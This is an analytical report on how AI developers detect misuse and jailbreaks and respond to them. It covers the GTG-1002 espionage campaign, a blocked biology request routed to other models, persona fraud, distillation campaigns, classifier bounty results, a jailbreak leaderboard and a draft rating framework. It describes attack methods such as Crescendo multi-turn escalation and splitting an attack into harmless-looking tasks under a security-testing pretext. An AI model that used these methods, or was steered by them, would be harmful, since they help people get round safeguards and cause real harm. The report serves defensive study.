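Microsoft's researchers identified Crescendo, a tactic that moves towards a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages. According to Kumari, Microsoft advises companies to screen prompts and responses, restrict access to data and monitor AI activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions that Google has published a tracker of adversarial distillation, the covert copying of a model through its answers.

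These secondhand descriptions don't show whether any of the three companies uses anomaly detection to find new tactics, or how the companies feed their experts' verdicts back into the detectors. The descriptions therefore don't support ranking the companies against Anthropic.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

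The attack was new in how much of it the model carried out. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators presented the work as legitimate security testing, and their software divided it into small technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so a detector that scored one request at a time would have had little evidence of an attack.

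Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". This suggests that evidence built up over many requests, but Anthropic hasn't said whether the trigger was a volume limit, repeated flags from a classifier, an anomaly score or an observant employee.

Other traits of the attack would have been unusual for a human user. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) The amount of data going into the model also differed greatly from the amount of text coming out. An anomaly detector could use both signals, but Anthropic presents them as evidence that the attack ran autonomously and doesn't say that either one led it to detect the attack.

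The Threat Intelligence team confirmed the attack, using Claude extensively to analyse the data. Over ten days, the team mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic published its findings in mid-November, about two months after it detected the attack. By then it had improved its cyber classifiers and was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

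The ten days cover only the investigation. Anthropic hasn't said how long the campaign had been running, how many conversations its experts labelled, or when the improved classifiers went into service. It also hasn't published a test of the new classifiers on this tactic, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers would have caught the campaign sooner.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals, now used this tactic.

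### A blocked request that exposed a network

In another case from that report, a classifier for known harms provided the first lead. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier had blocked all the exchanges connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

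Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A classifier for biological content can't detect such an arrangement from one prompt, so investigators had to connect the prompt with the accounts and software behind it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm.

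The platform normally reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which doesn't store the content of conversations. This limits anomaly detection as well as human review, because an operator can't later cluster or label conversations that nobody kept. A detector could still score them as they happen.

Anthropic completed the investigation and banned the accounts in May. The operator regained access within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic says it is building its findings into new detection measures, but the case study doesn't describe or date these measures. It also doesn't give the time between the blocked request and the start of the investigation.

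Two further searches found activity that a single classifier's alarms would miss. In one, a researcher studying avian influenza had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic believes the researcher turned to these because of the safeguards on its stronger models. The other search was a targeted audit based on who was behind the conversations. It covered 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

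### Ordinary conversations from unusual accounts

Sometimes fraud isn't visible in any single conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that an app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on over 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app.

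In the case study, Anthropic doesn't say what first alerted it to the scheme. It does say that it often catches accounts like these through its broader efforts to detect account abuse, because they belong to networks that resell access. The case therefore supports looking at groups of accounts, but it isn't evidence that a statistical test on conversations found the scheme.

Campaigns to copy a model leave more obvious traces. Anthropic attributes the largest one it has measured to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, which would be very unusual for a person but not for a company's software. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

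In another campaign, a lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger attack. An operator that notices such testing while it is under way can label the successful attempts and update its defences before the larger attack begins.

### The latest Constitutional Classifiers

Bug bounties can also reveal new jailbreaks. Anthropic's weapons filter, Constitutional Classifiers, originally checked prompts and responses separately. Further human testing revealed two classes of attack that this design missed because the harm was clear only when the prompt and response were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads both, then added lighter first stages to reduce the compute required.

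The table compares the versions, with cost relative to the previous generation. "High-risk" again means success on more than five of the bounty's eight questions.

| Version | Relative cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
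| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers need less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published version.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from the 0.38% it published for the first version to 0.05% for the final system. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

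The evidence of greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Attempts by the same participant also aren't independent, and the team changed the bounty's rewards and questions between rounds.

No participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in the final system, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. Automated attackers may do better than bounty participants, as AISI's search did against Constitutional Classifiers.

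The redesign is a documented case of new attacks leading to a change in a detector, but Anthropic hasn't published how long it took from the first such attack to the new system. It is also only partly clear how individual attacks are used as training data. Cunningham and colleagues held out some participants' exchanges from training to test their probes, which implies that they trained on exchanges from other participants. Their main training data are synthetic, and they suggest adding examples that are more like live traffic.

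### What outsiders can test and report

Independent tests can check whether a deployed system stops publicly known attacks. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four companies' models with combinations of more than 60 published techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity.

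| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Each model faced 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. Because the building blocks were public, the results show how well each company had dealt with known techniques more than how quickly it would notice an unfamiliar one.

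Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix one once they know about it. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so both the test and this criticism come partly from the same organisation. Anthropic has a reporting channel on the bounty platform HackerOne, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

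Companies can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. A warning could give another operator a labelled example of a tactic before its own detector flags one.

### The draft Jailbreak Rating Framework

Once a company has confirmed a jailbreak, it has to decide how urgently to respond. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework intended to give companies a common scale. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyber misuse. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that each member's safety framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

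Raters score a successful jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four dimensions. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Close to the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
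| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from a skilled person | A novice can run an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it sets limits on the final rating. A public jailbreak that anyone can use would still rate low if it offered nothing beyond freely available tools. The company should still address a problem that scores 0, but through ordinary policies and security practices.

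Because the rating compares a jailbreak with existing tools, the same jailbreak can lose points as other models improve. Anthropic proposed a similar scale in July 2026 and illustrated this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have given attackers a large advantage. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner can detect the flaw. Companies therefore need to date each rating and review old ones.

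The ratings could help experts working through a review queue decide which confirmed tactics to address first. They can't replace the expert label, because the framework applies only after someone has established that a jailbreak works. They also don't account for how often people use the tactic or how many of those attempts the detector catches. A jailbreak rated moderate that thousands of accounts use every day might deserve a faster response than a critical one known only to the researcher who reported it.

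The framework is still a draft. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21, 2026, plans to test the scale on different jailbreaks, and advises against relying on it in the meantime. No published evidence yet shows that different companies would give the same jailbreak the same rating.

### Figures that would allow an outside check

An outsider would need four figures to judge a whole system of detection and expert feedback, and companies rarely publish them. Anthropic has released close substitutes for all four.

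| Figure needed | Nearest published number | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic flagged | How many flagged exchanges were real attacks |
| Missed attacks | One high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 bounty attempts | An estimate of attacks missed in live traffic |
| Label counts | 13,873 observations of malicious activity | How many cases experts read, how many were harmless, and how often experts disagreed |
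| Time to update | Ten days to investigate GTG-1002 | The time from the first attack to detection, and from detection to an improved classifier |

The 0.05% flag rate, or 50 exchanges in every 100,000, could mean very different levels of precision. If the system catches every attack, its precision is 2% when one exchange in 100,000 is an attack and 20% when ten are.

The 13,873 observations come from a study in which Anthropic matched malicious activity to an existing framework of attack behaviour. Every observation fitted one of the framework's categories, but the behaviours that distinguished the most dangerous attackers had no category of their own. Counting labels by category would therefore not show how many new tactics the experts had found. Companies would have to report new tactics separately, with the dates of the first known use, the first alarm, the expert's confirmation and the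 update.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits. Companies have a reason to keep some details private, since naming the signal that exposed GTG-1002 could help the next group avoid it. Publishing quarterly figures for precision, audited misses, labels and update times would help attackers much less. An independent auditor could check those figures against a sample of cases without publishing any conversations or detection rules.
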